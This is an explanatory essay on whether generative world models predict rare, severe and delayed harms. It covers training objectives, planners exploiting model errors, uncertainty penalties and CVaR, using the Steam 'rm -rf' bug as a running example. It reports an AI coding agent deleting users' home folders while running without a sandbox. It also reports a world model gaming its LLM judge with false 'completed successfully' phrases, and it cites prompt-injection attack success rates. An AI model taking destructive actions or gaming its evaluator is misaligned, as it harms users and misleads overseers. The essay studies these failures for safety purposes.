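# Whether generative world models capture rare catastrophic outcomes of actions

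## World models and what it means to capture a rare outcome

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next states of an environment from its present state and a proposed action. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality and test actions in it before acting. In machine learning, *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Jürgen Schmidhuber described an early control system with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 he and David Ha showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations generated by a world model. Today's world models generate video, text or internal codes, and they learn mostly from records of real events, most of which are harmless.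 The question is whether models trained this way accurately represent rare, severe and delayed consequences.

The Linux version of Steam, a program for buying and playing games, once came with a script containing a line that was usually harmless but could be catastrophic: `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`. The line deletes everything in the folder named by the variable STEAMROOT, which is normally Steam's own data folder. If the variable is empty, the computer runs `rm -rf "/"*` instead and starts deleting from the top of the file system. bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* reported that this happened when the data folder was missing, and that the command could then erase every file the user had permission to write, including those on external drives. GamingOnLinux's *steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) called the alarm overblown, because a user had to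 do some rather specific things to trigger the bug. ShellCheck's *SC2115*, a help page for a program that checks such scripts for mistakes, uses this line as its example and recommends `${STEAMROOT:?}`, which makes the command fail if the variable is empty.

AI agents now run such commands. In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux explained a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). In the most common case, the model had full access and no sandbox, tried to redefine the variable HOME as a temporary folder, and deleted the user's real home folder by mistake.

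A world model has to predict what such a line will do before anyone runs it. It is a distribution *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which gives the probability of each next state *s*′ given the current state *s* and the action *a*. If the input were the complete state of the machine, the outcome would be nearly certain, because that state includes whether the variable is empty. But an agent usually has only a history of observations, and *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this limit into its definition. If nothing on the screen so far reveals the value of STEAMROOT, the right prediction gives nearly all the probability to an emptied Steam folder and a very small share to a wiped disk. If an earlier line printed the variable as blank, the wiped disk should get almost all the probability. A rollout is a single simulated course of events drawn from this distribution.

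### What the models output and what people do with them

Wang and colleagues sort world models into five overlapping families by architecture. For rare outcomes, a coarser division by output is enough.

Video generators predict images. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes Cosmos-Predict2.5, which generates video from text, an image or a clip. Some variants take a robot's actions as input, and others generate the views from seven car cameras. Anyone can watch the output, but a convincing video may still show incorrect physics.

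Latent models for control compress each observation into a short list of numbers and predict how that list changes under an action. PlaNet used such a model to plan from raw pixels, and its successor, Dreamer, learned its behaviour from sequences generated by its model. MuZero, a game-playing system, predicts only the quantities its search uses, such as rewards and promising moves. These models take little compute to run, but a person can't tell from looking at the list of numbers whether it still represents a particular object, such as a pedestrian.

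Language models can simulate software. *MLE-World* (2026) predicts the terminal output of a machine-learning program without running it, given the program and a description of the machine it would run on. If the program would crash, the prediction includes the type of error. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a language model to simulate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web pages and Android apps.

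People use these models to plan, to train agents and to evaluate them, and a wrong probability has a different effect in each case. In planning, a search procedure simulates several candidate actions and picks the one with the best predicted result, so the model's error directly affects the choice. In training, a policy (the rule by which an agent picks actions) learns from generated experience, and it keeps any habits the model's errors produced, even though engineers may then discard the model. In evaluation, developers run a finished agent inside the model and score it. Zhang and colleagues describe how the same error can affect both training and evaluation: if a model understates the risk of skidding in rain, a vehicle may learn in it to drive too fast, and then score well in the same flawed simulation.

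The case for using world models anyway is strong. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, points out that agents excel where they can make many attempts quickly, as in games and competition mathematics, and lag where one attempt takes up a robot's time or months in a laboratory. Yang therefore proposes that agents learn mostly inside a world model and act in the real world mainly to collect data and check results. Safety is another reason, since an agent that practises on a live user account could move real money or do something irreversible. NVIDIA likewise presents a good simulator as a "safe proxy for the physical world".

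The opposing position is that the proxy is least reliable where errors do the most harm. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car turning left across traffic. Most likely, the car crosses unobstructed. A pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle is less likely, but that possibility may determine whether accelerating is defensible, and training that rewards likelihood or visual fidelity may suppress it. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) similarly distinguishes anticipating what is likely from having justified confidence that a system stays safe when rare events combine.

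Both sides argue from principle, and their arguments are surprisingly compatible. An agent most needs a simulator for actions that are too risky to try, but few records of their outcomes exist for the same reason. Ma and colleagues add that recorded data hold outcomes only for actions somebody took, so any prediction about a counterfactual action (one that nobody took from that starting state) rests on assumptions. Finding out how bad the resulting errors are requires testing, and Zhang and colleagues judge that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for assessing a world model in safety-critical use.

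### How the models learn

Training begins with distribution fitting, in which engineers collect sequences of observations and actions and adjust the model to make the recorded continuations as probable as possible. For a language model, this means maximising the sum, over the data, of log *p*(next observation | history, action). The Qwen Team did this in its first stage of training by next-word prediction. Video generators mostly use a related method, diffusion or its close relative flow matching, in which a network learns to turn random noise step by step into something that resembles the recorded clips. Ideally, the resulting model is calibrated, so an error message follows in about 3% of the situations where the model gives it a probability of 3%.

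That ideal concerns the records, though, and engineers select the records. NVIDIA started with 35 million hours of video, cut it into more than 6 billion clips, and kept about 4% of them after filtering for things like aesthetic quality, motion and distortion. The filters mainly target the quality of the footage, but there is no reason to expect that they left the share of accidents unchanged. The Qwen Team dropped sessions with graphical apps in which missing files or web errors had broken the link between an action and what followed. This makes sense for learning what a tap on a button does, but real apps also fail in these ways. The team also collected public terminal recordings, partly for the unusual errors they contain. Selection can therefore lower or raise the share of failures in the training data, and a model that fits that data perfectly may still have the world's frequencies wrong.

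Preference training comes afterwards and has a different objective. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as training a reward model on pairs of outputs to score the preferred one higher, then training the generator to produce outputs that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal by training the generator on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes how VideoDPO applies DPO to video, using software to build the pairs automatically. None of these methods trains the generator to match how often an event occurs. A person choosing the better of two clips of a left turn has no reason to consider how likely each outcome is. The reward is also only a proxy for what people want, and training can exploit its flaws.

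The Qwen Team encountered such a flaw. In the last stage of training, a second language model judged each predicted screen, scoring it for factuality, consistency and three other qualities. The world model began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions because they raised the score. The team responded by checking some predictions with fixed rules and by giving no credit for such phrases where the judge required an exact match. Because the judge was a language model, the case provides little evidence about human preferences, and it does not show how often the world model falsely predicted success. It does show that a training signal meant to improve a simulator's fidelity can reward claims of success.

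### Rarity, severity and delay

The word "catastrophic" tends to lump together properties that a model can get right or wrong separately.

An outcome is rare if it has a low probability given the state and the action, so its rarity depends on what the model has as input. Rarity is also hard to estimate from incident reports. Valve, the company behind Steam, had received "only a handful" of reports of the bug, according to PC Gamer's *Valve investigating scary sounding Steam bug on Linux*. We can't estimate a probability from that number without knowing how often the line ran and how often it ran with an empty variable.

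Severity is the size of the loss if the event happens, including whether anyone can undo it. In PC Gamer's account, one user lost the contents of a 3-terabyte external drive that held his backups. Someone with a second copy could have restored the same files in an afternoon.

Delay is the time between the action and the harm, or between the harm and the first sign of it. Steam reinstalled itself for that same user after a restart, and everything seemed fine until he looked at his files. A prediction that ended at the restart and covered only what was on the screen could have been entirely accurate and still contained no warning. Ma and colleagues give a traffic example in which the harm itself comes late. A slightly aggressive merge causes no collision but sets off a chain of braking further back.

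The outcomes at issue here are tail outcomes, which are improbable and severe. Many are also delayed. A program crash caused by a typing error, by contrast, is common, mild and immediate.

### Support, probability and use

The claim that a world model captures a rare outcome can mean three things, and evidence for one is often wrongly presented as evidence for another.

*Support* means that the model can produce the outcome at all. Taken literally, this is a weak test for a language model, which gives every possible text at least a minute probability unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely words. In practice, the test is whether the outcome turns up in a feasible number of rollouts, or on request. The Qwen Team's model accepts such requests. One of its prompts tells the simulated machine to run out of disk space halfway through an installation and specifies the error to show. A latent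 model can lack support entirely, because its compressed state may have lost the relevant fact. Ma and colleagues note that better calibration cannot recover a hazard that the model does not represent.

The *probability* test is whether the model gives the outcome its true chance of occurring. As Ma and colleagues write, "Generability is not credibility." A simulator that produces a full disk on request passes the support test, but that doesn't show how often it would predict a full disk unprompted.

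*Use* means that a decision made with the model takes account of the outcome. Ma and colleagues propose testing this by comparing the decision with and without the branch that contains the outcome, to see whether the ranking of the actions changes, an action stops being admissible, or an action needs more evidence first. Anyone who removes a branch must also state how they reassign its probability.

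An example with round numbers shows how the three differ. Suppose a clean-up command has a true chance of 1 in 10,000 of causing harm that would cost 1,000,000. The expected loss, probability times cost, is 100. A safe alternative, such as making a full backup first, costs 50. The backup is worth it whenever the chance of harm exceeds 50 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000.

| Chance of harm according to the model | Expected loss from the command | Cheaper choice |
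|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the true value) | 100 | Backup, at 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Command |
| 0 | 0 | Command |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Backup, at 50 |

The model that puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 passes the support test but gets the probability wrong, and here it leads to the same choice as a model that leaves out the harm entirely. The model that puts it at 1 in 1,000 is also wrong by a factor of ten, but it leads to the right choice. An error in probability changes the decision when it moves the estimate across the break-even point. Experience would not soon reveal the mistaken choice, because someone who runs the bare command 1,000 times saves 50,000 in backups and has about a 90% chance of seeing no harm.

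A planner can misuse a correct probability. Suppose the model gives the harm its true probability of 1 in 10,000, and a planner estimates the expected loss by averaging eight rollouts. The chance that at least one of the eight contains the harm is about 0.08%. In the other 99.92% of decisions, the planner computes an expected loss of zero and runs the command. A planner that follows only the most likely future never counts the harm. And if the loss function assigns a wiped disk a loss of 100,000 instead of 1,000,000, the expected loss drops from 100 to 10, just as it does when the probability is ten times too low. Ma and colleagues object to any single score of probability times severity, because outcomes with equal scores can differ in their chances of recovery. Their objection is reasonable, but a system that gets this product wrong is unlikely to do better on a more complex measure.

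Small samples mislead evaluators in the same way as planners. If an event has probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit after *n* runs without an event:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The upper limit is about 31% after 8 clean runs and 5.8% after 50. It takes about 60,000 clean runs to bring it below the break-even value of 1 in 20,000. Those runs must also test the relevant case, since trials with STEAMROOT properly set reveal nothing about what happens when it is empty. The limit applies only to the process that produced the runs, so real executions bound the real risk, while rollouts bound the probability inside the model. Fifty clean rollouts are compatible with a model that assigns the deletion a probability of 1 in 20 and with one that assigns it zero.

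## Theory: how training and planning treat rare, severe and delayed outcomes

### Likelihood weights errors by frequency

Enough rollouts of a trained model will show how much probability it assigns to a harm. The mathematics of training gives some idea beforehand of how large that probability will be.

Distribution fitting minimises the log-loss, which is the sum of −ln *q* over all recorded cases, where *q* is the probability the model assigned to what actually happened. An outcome assigned a probability of 50% adds 0.69 nats to the loss, and one assigned 1 in 10,000 adds 9.2 nats.

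Suppose that a clean-up command wipes the disk with true probability *p*, and the model predicts *q*. Averaged over many cases, the model's loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

If *p* = 1 in 10,000 and *q* = 1 in 100,000, the wiped disks add about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ nats per case. The clean runs subtract about 0.9 × 10⁻⁴, because the model assigns them a slightly higher probability than it should. The net penalty is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ nats per case, about the same as for a model that predicts 49.2% for an event with a true chance of 50%. So correcting an error of less than one percentage point about a coin flip reduces the penalty about as much as correcting a tenfold error about a wiped disk. The formula has no term for severity, so the penalty would be the same if the rare outcome were a misspelt file name.

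Overestimating the chance brings a larger penalty than underestimating it by the same factor. A model that puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, ten times too high, has a penalty of 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ nats, nearly five times that of the model that is ten times too low. Yet in the earlier backup example, the overestimate led to the right choice, unlike the underestimate.

Log-loss does, however, heavily penalize a model for ruling out a rare outcome. As *q* approaches zero, −ln *q* grows without limit, so a model that gives a wiped disk zero probability has infinite loss as soon as one appears in the data. Even at *q* = 1 in a billion, one wiped disk adds 20.7 nats, about as much as predicting thirty fair coin flips. The expected log-loss is also lowest when every prediction equals the true probability, however small. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, distribution fitting would therefore get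 the rare cases right. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) take a similar view of text in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*. They write that next-word training puts statistical probability ahead of correctness and safety, but they accept that supervised training can teach those qualities if the data represent them well enough. Rare outcomes are a problem when the data and the model are limited, because getting them right then lowers the loss so little.

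*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves a limit on fixing this with a different score. The limit holds for every proper scoring rule, meaning every rule under which no forecast does better on average than the true distribution, including rules that weight the tail more heavily. Suppose the true distribution is *G* and the forecast mixes in a small share *λ* of another distribution *F*. The forecast's expected score is then worse than a perfect one by at most *λ*/(1 − *λ*) times a constant, so the difference approaches zero as *λ* does, even if the worst case under *F* is far more severe. For example, if losses under *G* never exceed 100 and losses under *F* reach a billion, a forecast with one part *F* in a million has an almost perfect score and a worst case of a billion. The same argument applies when the true distribution has the extra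 tail and the forecast omits it. The proof requires finite expected scores, so it doesn't cover a forecast that gives a possible outcome zero probability under the log-loss.

The theorem is narrower than its title suggests and concerns features such as the largest possible loss and the rate at which a tail thins out. A proper score can assess the probability of one named event, such as a wiped disk, because that probability is an ordinary average. In practice, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

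### What the records leave out

The unlimited penalty for predicting zero applies only if the harm is in the data. With 5,000 recorded executions and a true chance of 1 in 10,000, the probability that no record contains the harm is

(1 − 0.0001)^5,000 ≈ 61%

If none of the 5,000 records contains the harm, the log-loss on them is lowest when the model gives the harm zero probability. There is a further 30% chance of exactly one harmful record, and counting would then put the risk at 1 in 5,000, twice its true value of 1 in 10,000. Counting 5,000 records therefore gives an estimate of either zero or at least double the true risk. It takes about 30,000 records to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm even once.

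Unlike a simple count, a neural network uses the same parameters for many situations, so it may transfer what it learned from other deletion commands, or from forum posts about empty variables, to a command whose recorded runs all went well. This is the best reason to expect large models to do better than these figures. But the 5,000 clean records also push the model's estimate of the risk towards zero, and theory doesn't settle which effect is stronger.

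The records also contain few dangerous actions, because competent people avoid them or check first. If administrators catch nine out of ten empty variables before running the command, the recorded rate of harm falls to about 1 in 100,000, and the chance that 5,000 records contain no case rises to 95%. An accident can also destroy its own record, for example by wiping the disk that holds the log. In driving data, the share of safety-critical events also shrinks rapidly as scenes become more complex, which Ma and colleagues call the "curse of rarity".

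More data does not help when people chose the recorded actions using information that the recording lacks. Suppose a pedestrian is hidden from a car's camera at 1% of left turns, and human drivers notice nine out of ten of these pedestrians and wait. Among the recorded turns where the driver accelerated, only about 0.1% involve a hidden pedestrian. A model can fit those recordings perfectly and predict a risk of 0.1%. But a planner that sees only the camera image and accelerates every time will accelerate toward a hidden pedestrian at 1% of turns, ten times the predicted rate.

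Even without hidden information, training on records of only one action in a situation doesn't determine what a model predicts for other actions. The log-loss sums −ln *q*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) over the actions that people took. If every record of a full disk shows someone moving files to the bin, no term in the sum involves permanently deleting them from the same state. Two models can therefore make the same predictions for every record but completely different ones for permanent deletion. Those predictions come from each model's architecture and from similar cases elsewhere in the data.

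Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* that this happens in practice, even for actions close to the recorded one. They took a recorded step from a simulated control task, held the starting state and the outcome fixed, and varied the action they gave to a latent world model. In all four environments, they found nearby actions whose predicted outcomes were closer to the recorded outcome than the model's prediction for the recorded action. When they ran those actions in the simulator, the result was further from the recorded outcome, so a planner aiming for that outcome would have preferred the wrong action.

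The proposed remedy is an extra training term. For each record, it takes one step from the recorded action towards a nearby one with a lower prediction error, then penalises the model if these nearby actions have lower errors than the recorded ones on average. With this term, one model's success rate rose from 59% to 65% on a cube-moving task, and another's rose from 82% to 95.8% on a strict version of a navigation task. The method needs no new data, but it compares only actions close to the recorded one. Success meant reaching a goal, so the gains are weak evidence of how well the models predict the results of dangerous actions that nobody tried.

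### Delayed harm

Engineers cut long recordings into windows before training. If the harm comes after the window containing the action ends, no training example contains both. In the case of the Steam user who lost his backups, a window that ended at the restart would show the command without any ill effects, and a later window would show only the empty drive. A model fitted to both could learn the correct overall frequency of empty drives without connecting them to the command.

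A model trained on short windows can still predict far ahead, because each predicted state in a rollout becomes the start of the next step. Wang, Gao and colleagues trained on pairs of frames and let the planner chain the predictions. A rollout reveals a delayed harm only if every intermediate state retains the early sign of it, such as a missing folder. If the model retains the sign with probability 0.9 per step, a harm that is certain to follow after 20 steps appears in only about 12% of rollouts (0.9^20). A harm with a true chance of 1 in 10,000 then appears in about 1 in 82,000 rollouts, well below the 1 in 20,000 at which the backup stops being worthwhile. Retaining the sign with probability 0.99 per step is enough for 20 steps (82% of rollouts keep it) but not for 200 (13%).

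Training a model to predict the next step does little to prevent this loss. A missing folder may change nothing on the next ten screens, so a model that loses track of its absence can predict those screens equally well. Latent models built around a task are especially prone to this problem. In their safety survey, Wang and colleagues note that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact that matters for choosing a safe action. They describe a robot whose internal state loses the location of a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and the robot may be too close to stop by the time the obstacle reappears.

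Errors also accumulate over a rollout. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that each step starts from the model's own previous prediction, so the simulated states drift away from the training data and error grows faster than linearly with the horizon. If a rollout goes wrong with probability *ε* at each step and never recovers, the chance that it has gone wrong by step *t* is at most *tε*, so the expected number of wrong steps over *H* steps is at most *εH*(*H* + 1)/2. At 1% per step, this bound is 2.1 wrong steps out of 20 and 8.2 out of 40, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples it. The drift has no particular direction, so a rollout can include disasters that would not happen or miss ones that would.

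Delay is also a problem for agents that learn directly from the real world. Yang describes how an agent's policy keeps changing while it waits for a late result, so the training software has to reweight old experience to fit the new policy. These weights grow or vanish exponentially with the number of updates, which makes training unstable. High-cost actions are rare and can have a large effect on the result, so the instability is worst for the most consequential decisions. Yang sees this as a reason to use world models, which predict a result immediately. But the prediction is useful only if the model has learned about the delayed harm.

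### Preference training

Distribution fitting at least aims at the right frequencies. Preference training has another aim, and a short derivation gives its effect on a rare outcome. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the usual objective, which DPO and RLHF share. For a fixed input, let *q*(*y*) be the probability of outcome *y* in the model before preference training, *π*(*y*) its probability afterwards, and *r*(*y*) its reward. Training maximises

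Σ *π*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − *β* Σ *π*(*y*) ln(*π*(*y*)/*q*(*y*))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and *β* sets the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the solution in a few lines. Because the new probabilities must add up to 1, we attach a multiplier *μ* to that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each *π*(*y*) to zero:

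*r*(*y*) − *β*(ln(*π*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)) + 1) + *μ* = 0

Solving for *π*(*y*) gives

*π*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* is the same for every outcome and makes the total 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that this maximiser is unique and notes that physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann distribution.

Now suppose that a collision has a probability of 1% before preference training, and that its reward is lower by 3*β* than that of an uneventful drive. Its weight falls by a factor of e³, or about 20, and its new probability is

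0.01 × e⁻³ / (0.01 × e⁻³ + 0.99) ≈ 0.05%

A gap of 3*β* can reflect a slight preference. In the standard model of pairwise choices that Rafailov and colleagues use, a rater picks the outcome with the higher reward with probability 1/(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is the difference in reward. If *β* is 0.1, a gap of 3*β* means that raters choose the uneventful clip 57% of the time. For the clean-up command, which has a true risk of 1 in 10,000, a gap of 0.7*β* is enough to push the estimate below the break-even point. At the same *β*, raters with that gap choose the uneventful clip 52% of the time.

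The effect reverses if raters prefer outputs that show or mention danger. If the reward for outputs with a collision is higher by 3*β*, the predicted probability of a collision rises from 1% to about 17%. An exaggerated warning may lead to the right choice in a single decision, as the backup example showed, but a model that predicts a collision at one turn in six is of little use to a planner that has to make many turns.

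In principle, preference training could correct a wrong probability. If the model gives an event a tenth of its true probability, raising the event's reward by about 2.3*β* would correct the error. But raters would have to know the event's true frequency to supply that reward.

The formula makes a disliked outcome less likely without removing it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows formally that if the starting model gives every option some probability, so does the optimum. In this ideal form, preference training changes probabilities but preserves support. Real training may not reach the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when *β* is small and the model cannot represent the optimum exactly, training tends to concentrate on a few high-reward outputs because those are easy to learn. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse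 in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to concentrate to the reward objective itself, which the KL term only counteracts. An outcome that starts at 1% would be among the first lost in such a collapse. The experiments in the next section address how much of this happens in trained models.

A video model can leave a harm out of its footage and still predict it. Rafailov and colleagues make a similar distinction for language models. If half of all people believe some misconception, a good model should learn that they do, but it shouldn't state the misconception as true in half of its answers. Similarly, a video model might display a notice that a collision occurs instead of showing the injured pedestrian. This changes only the presentation, so a planner can still use the prediction. If the model instead shows the pedestrian stepping back onto the kerb, its prediction is false.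 Preference training on the clips alone doesn't distinguish between these two changes, since both remove the footage that raters disliked. A developer who wants to keep graphic content off the screen can avoid this problem by having the model output the event and the picture separately, and applying preference training only to the picture.

### Planners and the model's mistakes

A model that is right almost everywhere can still be wrong about the action a planner picks, because the planner picks whichever plan looks best under the model. Suppose it compares 200 candidate plans, of which 20 are dangerous shortcuts, and the model has a risk recall of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the dangerous ones. On average, the model is wrong about only one of the 200 plans. But an unflagged shortcut looks better than every safe plan, so the planner chooses a dangerous plan whenever the model misses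 at least one. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Searching more plans raises the chance, to 99.4% for 1,000 candidates in the same proportions.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model", by analogy with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. *CriticJEPA* (2026) draws the same parallel and adds that optimisation can favour actions that are unlike those in the training data and for which the model's predictions are wrongly optimistic.

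*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. One planner, the cross-entropy method, draws many action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted results and draws new ones near them. With the standard planner, longer planning increased the model's confidence but made the plan worse. In seven of the thirteen combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

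*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the predicted and actual returns of plans in a simulated navigation task. All the planners overestimated returns by similar amounts, 2.05 to 2.19 with 10-step plans and 2.41 to 2.56 with 30-step plans. A planner that combined gradients with sampling exploited the model no more than sampling alone. The paper attributes the overestimation to the way its value estimates were fitted, which favours high returns. These results suggest that more powerful search does not always make overestimation worse, though it did grow with the length of the plan.

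*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a better model could rule the problem out. It defines exploitation as a reversal of rank, where policy A has a higher expected return than policy B in the real world but a lower one in the model. The paper proves that such a pair exists for practically every imperfect model, as long as the policies can vary continuously. The proof can be pictured as two landscapes over the space of policies, whose heights are the returns in the world and in the model. Unless the two slopes point the same way everywhere, a small step somewhere goes uphill in the model and downhill in the world. The policies before and after that step are A and B. The result still holds if we consider only near-optimal policies.

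The existence of a reversed pair does not mean that a planner will find it or that the difference matters, and the paper concedes that small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a safety concern. It therefore also bounds their size. Let *δ* be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action, and let *H* be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the factor by which each further step counts for less. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, a rearrangement of the paper's theorem shows that no reversal can exceed

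*H*(*H* − 1)*δ* / (1 + (*H* − 1)*δ*)

on both sides. A model that leaves out a harm with a chance of 1 in 10,000 and is otherwise perfect has *δ* = 0.0001. At a horizon of 10 the limit is about 0.009, which sounds negligible. But the limit scales with the range of the rewards, and if the harm costs 1,000,000 it becomes about 9,000. At a horizon of 100 it is about 980,000. These are worst cases, which the paper shows some environments reach. They explain how a model with an excellent average accuracy can still rank a disastrous plan first, and why a guarantee that is adequate for a game may be worthless for a disk.

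Planning over a shorter horizon tightens the guarantee and reduces exploitation of model errors, but it handles delayed harm less well, because a planner that looks ten steps ahead gives no weight to a loss at step fifty.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Another defence is to keep the planner away from places where the model is unreliable. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proposed this for agents that learn from a fixed set of records and can't collect more. Their method replaces the reward *r*(*s*, *a*) with

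*r*(*s*, *a*) − *λu*(*s*, *a*)

where *u* estimates how wrong the model may be about that action in that state, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. They proved that if *u* is never smaller than the model's true error, the penalised return in the model is a lower bound on the real return. An agent that does well under the penalty then does at least as well in reality.

The condition on *u* matters most for rare harms. In the clean-up example, *u* would only need to equal 0.0001, the probability that the model misplaces. With rewards of up to 1,000,000 in size and *γ* = 0.9, the theorem sets *λ* at 9,000,000, which makes the penalty 900, well above the 50 for a backup. But nobody knows the true error, so Yu and colleagues estimate it heuristically from the variance that the learned models predict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common approach as training several models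 on the same data, called an ensemble, and using their disagreement as *u*. If none of the 5,000 records contains a wiped disk, all the models are likely to predict a clean run, and their agreement puts both *u* and the penalty close to zero.

Ensembles do better with unfamiliar actions, where the models have little data and their predictions tend to differ. This is useful in practice, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applied a MOPO-type penalty to policies for physical robots. A familiar command with a hidden rare failure is harder to catch because nothing about it looks unusual. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also notes that disagreement measures uncertainty from lack of data, not the randomness of the environment. Even if every model in an ensemble had learned the risk of 1 in 10,000 exactly, their predictions would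 agree and the penalty would be zero.

MOReL, a method from the same year, uses a hard threshold and ends any simulated trajectory that enters a region of high uncertainty. MOPO's gradual penalty lets an agent take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states. This can help in a locomotion task but is less attractive when a single step may be irreversible.

### CVaR and other tail measures

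Uncertainty penalties deal with what the model doesn't know, but a planner can also give more weight to the bad outcomes that the model does predict. The standard measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. If the clean-up command has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000, that harm makes up one hundredth of the worst 1% of cases, so the CVaR is 1,000,000 / 100 = 10,000. The table compares CVaR with the ordinary average for several predicted probabilities, counting a backup as a loss of 50.

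| Chance of harm according to the model | Average loss | Choice by average | CVaR (worst 1%) | Choice by CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the true value) | 100 | Backup | 10,000 | Backup |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Command | 1,000 | Backup |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | Command | 100 | Backup |
| 0 | 0 | Command | 0 | Command |

CVaR leads to the right choice even when the model's estimate is a hundred times too low, but it fails when the estimate is below 1 in 2,000,000. If the model never generates a harm, CVaR misses it at any level, because the harm is not among the model's worst outcomes. Tolerating underestimates also makes the rule too cautious in other cases. A planner that follows it would pay for the backup even when the true risk is 1 in 1,000,000 and the backup is a waste of money.

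The table's values are for a planner that uses the model's exact probabilities. If the planner instead estimates CVaR from 1,000 rollouts, the worst 1% consists of ten rollouts. Even with a perfect model, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 contains the harm is under 10%. If none does, the estimate is zero. If one does, the estimate is 100,000, which is ten times too high. Importance sampling can reduce the number of rollouts needed, but only for harms that the model can produce.

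Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, applied a generalisation of CVaR to software agents. They start from the observation that if most runs cost almost nothing and a few cost a great deal, the average can look acceptable while the system is unsafe. Their spectral risk measure is

*M* = ∫ *σ*(*u*) *F*⁻¹(*u*) d*u*, for *u* from *α* to 1

Here *F*⁻¹(*u*) is the cost below which a share *u* of runs fall, *α* is where the tail begins, and the weight *σ*(*u*) is larger for worse runs. With a constant weight, the formula reduces to CVaR.

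The system also gives the whole workflow a single risk budget. Before each step, it samples several candidate outputs, scores their risk with rules and a language model, and checks whether the tail measure fits within the remaining budget. A risky early step leaves less of the budget for later ones. This addresses a weakness of checking each step separately, where every step can pass while the total risk becomes dangerous.

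In tests with the language model Llama3-70B, the defence reduced the success rate of attacks that placed hostile instructions in the request from 87.75% to 43.5%. For instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, it reduced the rate from 45.5% to 13.95%. Performance on ordinary tasks did not suffer. These are substantial improvements, but attacks that succeed this often without a defence are not tail outcomes. If a harm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring, a set of 100 sampled outputs would include it only about 1% of the time. The cost rules might still catch a dangerous command by its text, but that protection would come mostly from the rules, not the tail measure.

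### Training on consequences

Both defences act after training. Ma and colleagues propose to start earlier, with what they call a risk-informed world model. Since no later correction can recover a hazard that the model does not represent, their illustrative training objective adds three terms to the usual one:

*L* = *L*(dynamics) + *λ*₁*L*(value) + *λ*₂*L*(risk) + *λ*₃*L*(recovery margin)

Each term measures a prediction error, and the weights *λ* determine how much each error influences the internal state that all four predictions share. A model that leaves out the hidden obstacle would now have high errors on risk and recovery, even if it predicts the next frame well. Training therefore accounts for severity directly, which it cannot do with the log-loss alone.

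The rest of the proposal covers how a system would use the model. The system would use its limited rollouts to simulate the most likely future and credible alternatives that could change the decision, and it would look further ahead when an escape route is narrowing. It would store failures and near misses with their causes and consequences for use in later predictions. A separate safety filter would accept, change or reject each action. If the system had too little evidence before an irreversible step, it would gather more information, wait or fall back on a safe alternative.

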